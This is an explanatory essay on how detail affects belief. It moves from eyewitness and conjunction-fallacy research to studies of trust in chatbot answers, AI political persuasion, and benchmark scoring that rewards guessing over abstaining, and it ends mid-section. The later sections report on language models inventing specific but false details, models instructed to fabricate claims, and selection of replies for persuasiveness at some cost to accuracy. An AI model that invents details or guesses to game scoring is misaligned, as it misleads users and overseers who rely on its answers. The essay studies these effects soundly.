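It may be a mistake to infer that a witness who recalls details is reliable. Bell cites 1981 research by Gary Wells and Michael Leippe, who found that people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details than people who did not. A plausible reason is that someone studying a face is not looking at the surroundings.

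### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies gave mixed results. In four studies reported in 1994, Bell and J. B. Jones tested whether minor details made a witness seem more honest, and found no statistically significant effect in any of them. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because a juror can think that both witnesses are sincere and still believe the one who seems to remember more.

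Jones (1994) came closer to repeating the original test in a master's thesis, *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses*. Jones varied the amount of trivial detail, the strength of the witness's memory and the witness's confidence. Detail had no effect on judgments of guilt, or on how accurate, competent or consistent the witness seemed. Jones appears to be Bell's co-author, so the thesis may not be fully independent of the four studies on honesty.

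In *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) found that students rated a witness more favourably when that witness gave details and the opposing witness did not. Fifty students first listed or rated the things people typically buy in a convenience store. Another 283, acting as mock jurors, then read about a robbery trial in which two witnesses contradicted each other, and each witness mentioned typical items, unusual items or none. The effect appeared with both typical and unusual items.

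Iida and colleagues used similar details in a case where a witness had become more confident. Students at the University of Tokyo read about a shop clerk who was 100% confident in court that the defendant had robbed him. A police recording then showed that he had been only 50% confident when he picked the man out of a lineup. When the defence lawyer asked what had changed, the clerk either had no explanation or said he had since remembered more. In the vague version, he remembered that the robber "stole some items", and in the specific version, that the robber stole "two Clorets and one Mintia", which are Japanese mints. In a second experiment, he instead remembered what another customer had bought before the robbery.

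The table gives differences in the students' ratings of how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The unit is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Items the robber stole | Items another customer bought |
|---|---|---|
| Vague memory against no explanation | 0.84 | 0.59 |
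| Specific memory against no explanation | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Specific memory against vague memory | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Remembering the mints clearly helped the clerk compared with having no explanation. It is less clear whether naming the mints helped more than saying "some items", because the results in the last row were statistically inconclusive. Each group had only about 30 students, so the experiments could easily have missed a small difference. In both experiments, the researchers compared the specific and vague versions on ratings of accuracy, consistency, reliability and guilt. The specific version did better by 0.24 to 0.52 in seven of the eight comparisons, and there was practically no difference in the eighth.

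The drop from 47% to 6% is therefore a poor guide to how much difference detail usually makes. It came from one arrangement of the evidence, in which the opposing witness had just admitted a gap in her memory. The later studies are more consistent with an effect that is small or depends heavily on the circumstances.

### The conjunction fallacy

Detail can also make an event seem more likely when there is no witness to judge. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.

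The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high estimates.) By the conjunction rule, an added detail cannot make a statement more probable, yet the forecasters considered the longer description more than three times as likely.

One group of students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood, even though this description rules out floods with any other cause or in most other places.

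In both examples, the added detail supplies a cause. A sudden break in relations is hard to imagine, but it is easy to see how an invasion could lead to one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening.

In another of their experiments, students read about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked four possible findings from most to least probable. One finding was that he had killed an employee, and half the students saw a version that added a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police". Of the students who saw no motive, 23% thought the killing was more probable than that John P. was a drug addict, compared with 50% of those who saw the motive.

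Tversky and Kahneman observe that a lawyer can strengthen a case by guessing at a motive or method, although each guess can only make the full account less probable. They quote a character in *The Mikado*, a comic opera, who says such details give "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

### Did people misread the question?

The most famous example of the fallacy has a possible problem with its wording. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second option. But someone who sees the two options side by side might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make the second option a sensible choice.

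Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to rule out misreading. When students rated each statement separately on a scale from 1 to 9, 82% still rated the statement that Linda is a feminist bank teller higher than the statement that she is a bank teller. When the shorter statement spelled out that she might or might not be an active feminist, 57% still favored the longer one. When students chose which statement to bet $10 on, 56% chose the longer one. The share fell below half only among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% of whom favored the longer statement. Misreading may therefore explain some but not all of the answers.

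They also asked doctors to rank how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. Most ranked partial paralysis together with shortness of breath above partial paralysis listed by itself. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, while partial paralysis is very unusual. On average, 91% of the doctors made this kind of error across five such problems. The researchers then asked 62 of the doctors how they had read the items, and 60 said they had not assumed that the symptoms listed were the patient's only ones.

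The forecasting experiment avoids the problem in another way. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the two statements. People who read the first could not have taken it to mean a suspension without an invasion, because they had not read about an invasion.

However, although the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, this design makes it harder to accuse any individual forecaster of an error, because no one gave both estimates. Forecasters who read only about the suspension may not have thought of an invasion, while those who read the longer statement learned of a possible cause and could reasonably have revised their view of the whole situation. The design's limitation is not serious for the question of whether detail persuades, since people usually hear only one version of a story.

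Another objection is that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday English, so participants may have judged how good a story was rather than how often it would turn out to be true. This is supported by the fact that the fallacy becomes much less common when researchers ask how many people in a group fit each description.

Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in a bet that did not mention probability. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and students could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up within 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could come up only if the shorter one did. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, probably because its share of greens looked more typical of the die.

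Even if the objection about "probable" is right for other experiments, adding a cause would still have made an event seem more plausible. People may well use plausibility to decide whether to believe something they cannot check.

### Why trusting detail can be reasonable

A speaker's ability to give a detailed account is itself evidence, so a listener who finds a detailed account more convincing is not necessarily committing the conjunction fallacy. The conjunction rule applies to two statements judged on the same evidence.

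Suppose that half of all speakers are truthful, and that 60% of truthful speakers and 30% of liars give detailed accounts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detailed account comes from a truthful speaker is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67

The detail has raised the probability from 50% to 67%. The core claim is still at least as probable as the claim and its details together, but both can be more probable than if the speaker had been vague.

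Research on lying supports the assumption that truthful people give more detail. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used true and false accounts from earlier experiments. In one set, students described their previous 15 minutes on campus, and the liars had just carried out a staged theft of an exam. Trained coders found an average of 8.3 checkable details in the true statements and 3.5 in the false ones (*d* = 0.69). In interviews about a trip to a bus stop, they counted 38 details in true accounts and 26 in false ones (*d* = 0.96).

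The researchers then asked other people to judge such accounts. Some judged honesty in any way they liked. Others rated only how detailed the account was, and the researchers treated a high rating as a judgment that the account was true. The table gives the difference between average ratings of true and false accounts, again as *d*.

| Accounts | Rated for detail | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
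| Written alibis | 1.11 | 0.06 (free to use any cue) |
| Interview transcripts | 0.75 | 0.01 (free to use any cue) |
| Video interviews | 1.73 | 0.21 (rated how much the speaker looked away) |

These effect sizes are large partly because each person rated several accounts, which averages out some of the noise. The advantage in correct decisions was more modest. Ratings of detail correctly classified 65% to 67% of the written alibis, against 50% to 52% for unguided judgments. The best result came from live interviews, in which four interviewers scored detail from 0 to 10 and accepted any account that scored at least 6. They judged 79% of the 44 speakers correctly but still believed a third of the liars.

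Adding other cues made people less accurate. In the last two of the nine studies, people who judged by detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting.

All the liars in this research were following instructions. Verschuere and colleagues expect that liars with more at stake would be more likely to add detail to seem credible. Liars can also borrow real memories, for example by describing a genuine trip to a shop but moving it to another day. The studies covered only recent personal experiences, which truthful people could easily describe, so the method could unfairly count against an honest person whose memory had faded.

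*Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (Dando, Sandham and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly judging by detail can fail. In the study, 217 native Arabic speakers each watched one interview with a man who had seen someone damage a laptop. Observers were right 66% of the time overall, but only 23% of the time when the researchers told them to judge by detail. There were only two interviews, one truthful and one deceptive, so the drop may reflect those two men rather than Arabic speakers in general. The observers also had no other accounts to compare with, which made it harder to decide how much detail was enough.

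Detail is also less useful for detecting honest mistakes than for detecting lies. In *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, Helm and Chen (2025) showed members of the American public real identifications by witnesses who had watched a video of a laptop theft. Each person judged four identifications, two of which were correct, and people tended to believe the witnesses too readily. Those who relied on what the witnesses said were more accurate than those who drew inferences from things like the level of detail. This is a correlation, so people who looked for detail may have been worse judges for other reasons.

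People have long trusted detail when judging legal statements, and *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths* notes that researchers still look for particular kinds, such as unusual details and descriptions of emotions. But detail is a useful sign of truth only when it is hard to invent, and language models can invent it easily.

### A precise error or a vague truth

People also value precision because it makes an answer useful. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe an experiment they published in 1995. They told respondents that the United Nations had 159 countries in 1987 and asked which estimate of that number was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Although only the wide range contained the correct answer, 90% of respondents preferred the narrow one.

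Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the earlier paper, explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure error relative to the precision that the speaker claims:

(t − m) / g

Here *t* is the true answer, *m* is the middle of the range and *g* is its width. The narrow range has an error of (159 − 145) / 10 = 1.4, and the wide one has an error of about 0.06 in absolute value. The wide range is more accurate on this measure but gives the listener almost no information. Unjustified precision also increases the error. An estimate of "130–132" would have an error of 14, so a listener who knew the truth might like it less than a broader estimate that was about equally far out.

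This preference reflects a norm of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975: speakers should be suitably informative as well as accurate. A forecast that inflation next year will be between 2% and 20% will probably be correct, but few listeners will find it useful. Yaniv and Foster add that speakers are rewarded for precision sooner than for accuracy, because a listener can appreciate a precise answer at once but may learn only much later, if ever, whether it was right.

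Speakers adapt to this norm. When 43 students gave ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of, the ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. The typical student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who were free to be as vague as they liked still often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, especially when they knew little. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid choosing between an answer they doubted and one too vague to be useful.

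Even so, precision gives listeners some information about what a human speaker knows. In another of Yaniv and Foster's experiments, 44 students answered questions as if a friend had asked, choosing how precise to be. Narrower answers tended to have smaller errors, with an average correlation of 0.82 between width and error. The error was more than ten times the width of the range in only 1.8% of cases, so a person who names a decade may well name the wrong one but will rarely be off by a century.

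The United Nations experiment measured which estimate people thought was better, not which one they believed. The respondents already knew that the narrow range was wrong. Still, the result suggests why people might reward a speaker for precision even when they have reason to doubt the answer.

### When detail persuades

The kind of detail matters more than the amount. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man chosen at random from a health survey. 58% thought it more likely that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., and the share who thought the combination more likely fell to 29%. Both versions had the same number of details, but only Mr F.'s own age helped explain his heart attack.

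They concluded from this and similar experiments that a motive makes an act seem more likely if it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind immediately. A detail that clashes with the rest of a statement can make the statement seem less likely. Participants found it easy to believe that a man was bored by music, but thought it improbable that he was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby.

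In the courtroom experiments, trivial details helped a witness most clearly when the opposing witness offered none or admitted to having forgotten them. People who hear only one account can't make that comparison, so the experiments may overstate how much such details persuade them.

Listeners also seem to treat detail as a sign of knowledge more than of honesty. When people in Verschuere and colleagues' studies judged the written alibis without guidance, they rated the true ones at 27 and the false ones at 25 on a scale from −100 to 100, although the true ones contained more than twice as many checkable details. Likewise, minor details did not make witnesses seem more honest in the four studies by Bell and Jones. Detail is therefore more likely to persuade someone who already assumes the speaker is sincere and wants to know whether the speaker is well informed.

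## Do people trust a chatbot's answer more when it has more detail?

Mock jurors sometimes believed a witness more when the witness remembered trivial details. Since 2024, several experiments have tested whether people also trust a chatbot's answer more when it is detailed, even though a model can easily invent the details.

"More detail" can mean a longer answer, more checkable claims, more citations, or more specific claims. These usually change together. For example, adding the date of a conviction makes an answer longer and more specific and adds a claim, so it takes care to work out which change affected people's trust.

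### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

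Participants had little independent knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time.

For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the briefest explanation was "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and the longest was a paragraph about the conservation of momentum. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, compared with 24 to 34 for short ones and 9 for the briefest.

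Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with only a bare statement. The researchers had fixed the model's answer before varying the explanation, so longer explanations did not come with better answers. Longer explanations also did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, where 0.5 is chance.

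Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. But longer explanations also gave more reasons, so participants may have responded to the amount of content rather than the number of words.

### How far confidence exceeds accuracy

The same study compared people's confidence in the answers with the models' own. For a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. For a trivia question, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

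They measured errors in confidence by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × | confₘ − accₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the group's average confidence, and accₘ is the share of its answers that were right. An ECE of 0.26 means confidence differed from accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

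| Calibration error | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People's confidence, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People's confidence, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

With ordinary explanations, people's error was about two and a half times the model's for GPT-3.5, but only slightly larger for GPT-4o. On the multiple-choice questions, people's error came mainly from overestimating how often the models were right. People's confidence was also much worse than the models' own at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78).

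The last row of the table shows results for explanations worded to match the model's confidence. These explanations began with "I am not sure" when confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. This wording reduced the calibration error for all three models and raised people's AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.69.

The researchers reused the existing ratings, keeping those for explanations whose wording happened to fit the model's confidence, instead of showing only matched explanations to a new group of people. They also chose the cut-offs between "low", "medium" and "high" that gave the best results. The figures may therefore be somewhat optimistic. For GPT-3.5, however, the average error across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.203, still lower than with ordinary explanations.

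Matched wording helped participants recognise when the model was likely to be wrong, but they did not know the right answers, and their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

Confidence labels had a smaller effect in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). People rated the accuracy of responses labelled high-confidence at 3.77 on average, and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62, a difference of only about 0.16 standard deviations.

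### Explanations for wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of supporting detail more directly. They use "explanation" to mean the details that support an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it.

In their main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight yes/no questions with help from "Theta", an imaginary chatbot. The researchers prepared its responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and made half the answers wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

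| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with answers without an explanation more often when those answers were wrong. This is probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible. Comparisons within each column therefore show the effect of an explanation more clearly.

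When the chatbot, Theta, gave no sources, adding an explanation to its answer raised agreement by 11 percentage points if the answer was right and by 4.6 points if it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses had no sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so explanations seemed just as good when the answer was false. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, which would leave fewer chances to discover the mistake.

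Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that could have alerted participants to the error. For example, Theta wrongly answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

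This suggests that readers are less likely to notice a falsehood when the invented details agree with each other. But the researchers found these contradictions in the responses rather than adding them, and all three involved different questions, so those wrong answers may have been less plausible for other reasons.

### Citations

In the same experiment, sources were more helpful than explanations. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation removed most of this benefit. Participants agreed with 76.9% of wrong answers that came with both sources and an explanation, almost the same share as when Theta gave only an answer.

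Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened one on all four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open one. Careful participants may have been more likely both to open a source and to answer correctly, so reading the source may not explain the whole difference.

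These figures support Judge Durkin's view in the Keene case that many ordinary users would not check an AI Overview against the linked page. People may behave differently when they look up something that matters to them. But the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, while the pages linked in the Keene and Wolf River cases did not support the claims. Pages like those would help only readers who opened them and noticed the mismatch.

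A bad citation may look as good as a useful one to readers who do not check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's responses with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in responses with citations, even random ones, but less trust when they checked the citations. The citations may have disappointed them, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

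This is compatible with the finding that sources reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers, because Ding and colleagues measured how much people said they trusted answers, while agreement depends on which answer people choose. Sources also made Theta's users more confident in their own final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong.

### The number of claims

The largest study of how the amount of information affects persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments in which 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

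Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The researchers defined persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This measures change in political opinion, not trust in a factual answer.

They also measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o identified 466,769 claims in total. In a test sample, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

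Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to use stories or to appeal to the participant's moral values. The most persuasive instruction was to present facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion (95% interval: 0.23 to 0.38).

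The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence could also make arguments more relevant or better organised. Adding one claim to an answer would therefore not necessarily cause that much extra persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, which are combinations of model, instruction, training method and use of personal information. For models that their developers had post-trained, such as GPT-4.5, the figure is 75%. Neither percentage covers differences in how easily individual people were persuaded.

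The effect may be smaller for someone who reads a single answer. A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted them by about 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The study also used a reward model that predicted persuasion rather than people's preferences, which reward models usually predict. It was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations and how much participants' opinions changed in them. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

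Using a reward model with two open Llama 3.1 models increased persuasion by 2.32 points. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Nobody had set the reward model to favour claims, so the increase in claims shows that replies with more of them tended to score higher.

But the extra claims probably account for only a small part of the gain. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, leaving nearly 2 points that would come from other qualities of the replies.

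The method had less effect on commercial models, possibly because their replies were more alike and gave the reward model less variety to choose from. In the second experiment, it had no detectable effect on their persuasion. In the third, it increased their persuasion by 0.80 points and added 0.32 claims per conversation.

### True and false claims

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of human fact-checkers. Across all the models, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

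Telling some models to use information made them less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

GPT-4o also went from making fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. If the numbers had been exactly 10 and 25, inaccurate claims would have risen from about 2 to between 9 and 10, so roughly half of the 15 additional claims would have been inaccurate. The additional detail was less reliable than the decline in overall accuracy suggests.

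A similar pattern appears in the conditions that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. Conversations in these conditions averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the study. This works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, versus about one across the study.

According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, a news release about the paper, more persuasive models tend to be less accurate. But in the paper, among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

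Being false did not seem to make claims more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it shifted opinions by 0.73 points less than with the ordinary instruction to use information, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points.

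In a second analysis, the researchers compared conditions across the whole study. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. This fits the idea that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence without knowing how much of it is true, though it does not establish that true and false claims are equally persuasive.

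Some evidence points in the other direction. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading explanations from an AI system were more persuasive than accurate ones. The misleading explanations presented true claims as false or false claims as true, so they differed from the accurate ones in their argument as well as the accuracy of their details.

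### Specificity on its own

None of these results shows whether people are more likely to believe a false answer because it is more specific. Wu and colleagues varied the amount of detail in an experiment, but they changed several things at once. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Responses with little detail contained one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while detailed responses contained at least two of each.

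Detailed responses in a neutral tone, with neither hedging nor strong assertions, were associated with the largest changes in belief. The citations, facts or statistics in them could each have been responsible. The AI responses to the factual claims were always correct, so the experiment did not test how detail affects belief in false answers.

The closest test of specificity is *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025). In the study, 148 employees of the researchers' company read biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. On average, 43% of the atomic claims were false. One group read the original biographies, and another read versions in which vaguer statements replaced the false details. In the researchers' example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

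Participants trusted the vaguer versions more, with an average rating of 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.22 for the originals. They also rated the vaguer versions as more correct and about equally complete. A third group, which read biographies with the false details removed, also gave an average trust rating of 3.87.

This seems to contradict Yaniv and Foster's finding that people preferred a precise wrong estimate to a vague correct one, but the vague estimate in their experiment was almost useless. A reader still learns something from a biography that gives the right decade instead of an exact year.

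More importantly, Do and Geyer changed both how specific the details were and whether they were true. Every biography came with a link to the person's Wikipedia page, which participants opened in more than half of the tasks. Many who read the original biographies could therefore have discovered the errors and trusted the system less. The experiment shows that people can trust vague true statements more than specific false ones when they are able to check them, but it does not show which they would believe if they could not check.

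The table compares what the main experiments changed.

| | Length | Number of claims | Citations | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Changed | Changed with length | Not tested | Not controlled |
| Kim and colleagues | Changed with explanations | Changed with explanations | Changed separately | Not controlled |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Not controlled | Changed through instructions | Not tested separately | Not measured |
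| Wu and colleagues | Not controlled | Changed | Changed with claims | Changed partly, through statistics |
| Do and Geyer | Not controlled | Not controlled | Same link for everyone | Changed, along with truth |

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only how specific a false answer was. Researchers could do this by telling some people that an innocent official was convicted "in the spring of 2016" and others that the official was convicted "on 14 April 2016". Both versions would be false, contain the same number of claims and cite no sources, and the researchers could make them the same length.

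In *How Information Quality Shapes Trust and Information-Seeking Behavior In AI Chatbot Interactions*, Unlutabak, Velioğlu and colleagues (2026) announced a plan to compare clear and vague responses from an AI assistant in a trivia task. The study could come closer to answering this question if "vague" means less specific rather than harder to understand, and if some of the assistant's answers are wrong.

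## Does training reward models for adding detail?

Models make factual errors before post-training, but post-training affects how they present those errors. Developers use test scores and human ratings to adjust models and choose between versions. If added detail raises those scores or ratings, models will tend to add more of it, whether or not it is true.

### Test scores

Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday, and gives one point for the exact date and nothing for any other response. For a model that knows nothing about the person, the average scores (ignoring leap years) are:

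| Response | Chance of being true | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| An exact date | 1 in 365 | 1/365 |
| "In autumn" | About 1 in 4 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 |

A guess at someone's exact birthday is almost certainly wrong, but it is the only response that can earn a point. Even a model that knew the birthday was in autumn would do best by picking an autumn date, with about a 1 in 91 chance of being right.

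A little partial credit would change the best response. If a correct season earned some credit and a wrong date earned none, a model with no information about the date would score higher on average by naming a season instead of a date once that credit exceeded 4/365 of a point, or about 1% of full credit.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this argument in their *Nature* paper. Under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never the best choice because it has no chance of full marks, while at least one other response has some chance, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

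They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with problems such as factual errors, hallucinations or missing key information gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts.

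WildBench's scale also treats missing and invented details as similar faults. A model that invents a detail to fill a gap may therefore lose nothing if the grader notices, and it gains if the grader does not. Kalai and colleagues point out that language-model graders sometimes mark long incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

The researchers tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions to show how marking affects rankings. They first asked the questions without mentioning marks, then asked them again with a note that only fully correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

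| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct with the instruction to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong with the instruction to guess | 76.7% | 79.3% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, so a leaderboard that ignored wrong answers would rank it first. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and surpassed o4-mini's accuracy. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

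Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method of this kind on four models. Each model answered each question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives average scores per question, first with no penalty for a wrong answer and then with a one-point penalty.

| | No penalty, without the check | No penalty, with the check | Penalty, without the check | Penalty, with the check |
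|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, but it improved every model's score when wrong answers lost a point. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a reason not to use it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for test scores when they choose training data and methods. This is plausible, but the researchers did not train copies of a model under different marking schemes and compare the results.

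The argument also covers only details that a question asks for. A strict grader might even mark an answer down for a wrong detail that nobody requested. The pressure to add unrequested details more likely comes from ratings of whole answers.

### Specificity as a rating

In January 2020, Google introduced a chatbot called Meena, along with a measure called the Sensibleness and Specificity Average. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation.

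In Google's example, someone says "I love tennis". The reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would suit almost any remark. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific. The specificity test was necessary because a chatbot that answers every question with "I don't know" can do well on making sense alone. Meena scored 79% on the combined measure, and people scored 86%.

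Google used these ratings only to evaluate Meena, but it built them into LaMDA, a larger chatbot it described in detail in January 2022. Crowdworkers labelled whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting, and Google trained LaMDA to predict the labels. LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies, filtered out unsafe ones and chose the one with the highest predicted score. Sensibleness counted three times as much as either specificity or interestingness.

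"Specific" here meant suited to the conversation rather than factually precise. The tennis reply, for example, contains no date or number. But naming something is an easy way to make a reply specific, and the name doesn't have to refer to anything real. Even the tennis reply describes an enthusiasm that a program does not have.

Google's researchers knew that a specific reply could be false, and they scored LaMDA separately on groundedness, which measures how often authoritative sources support its claims about the world. LaMDA is an example of developers deliberately rewarding a kind of specificity, but it is not evidence that the reward made the model invent more facts.

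### Longer answers

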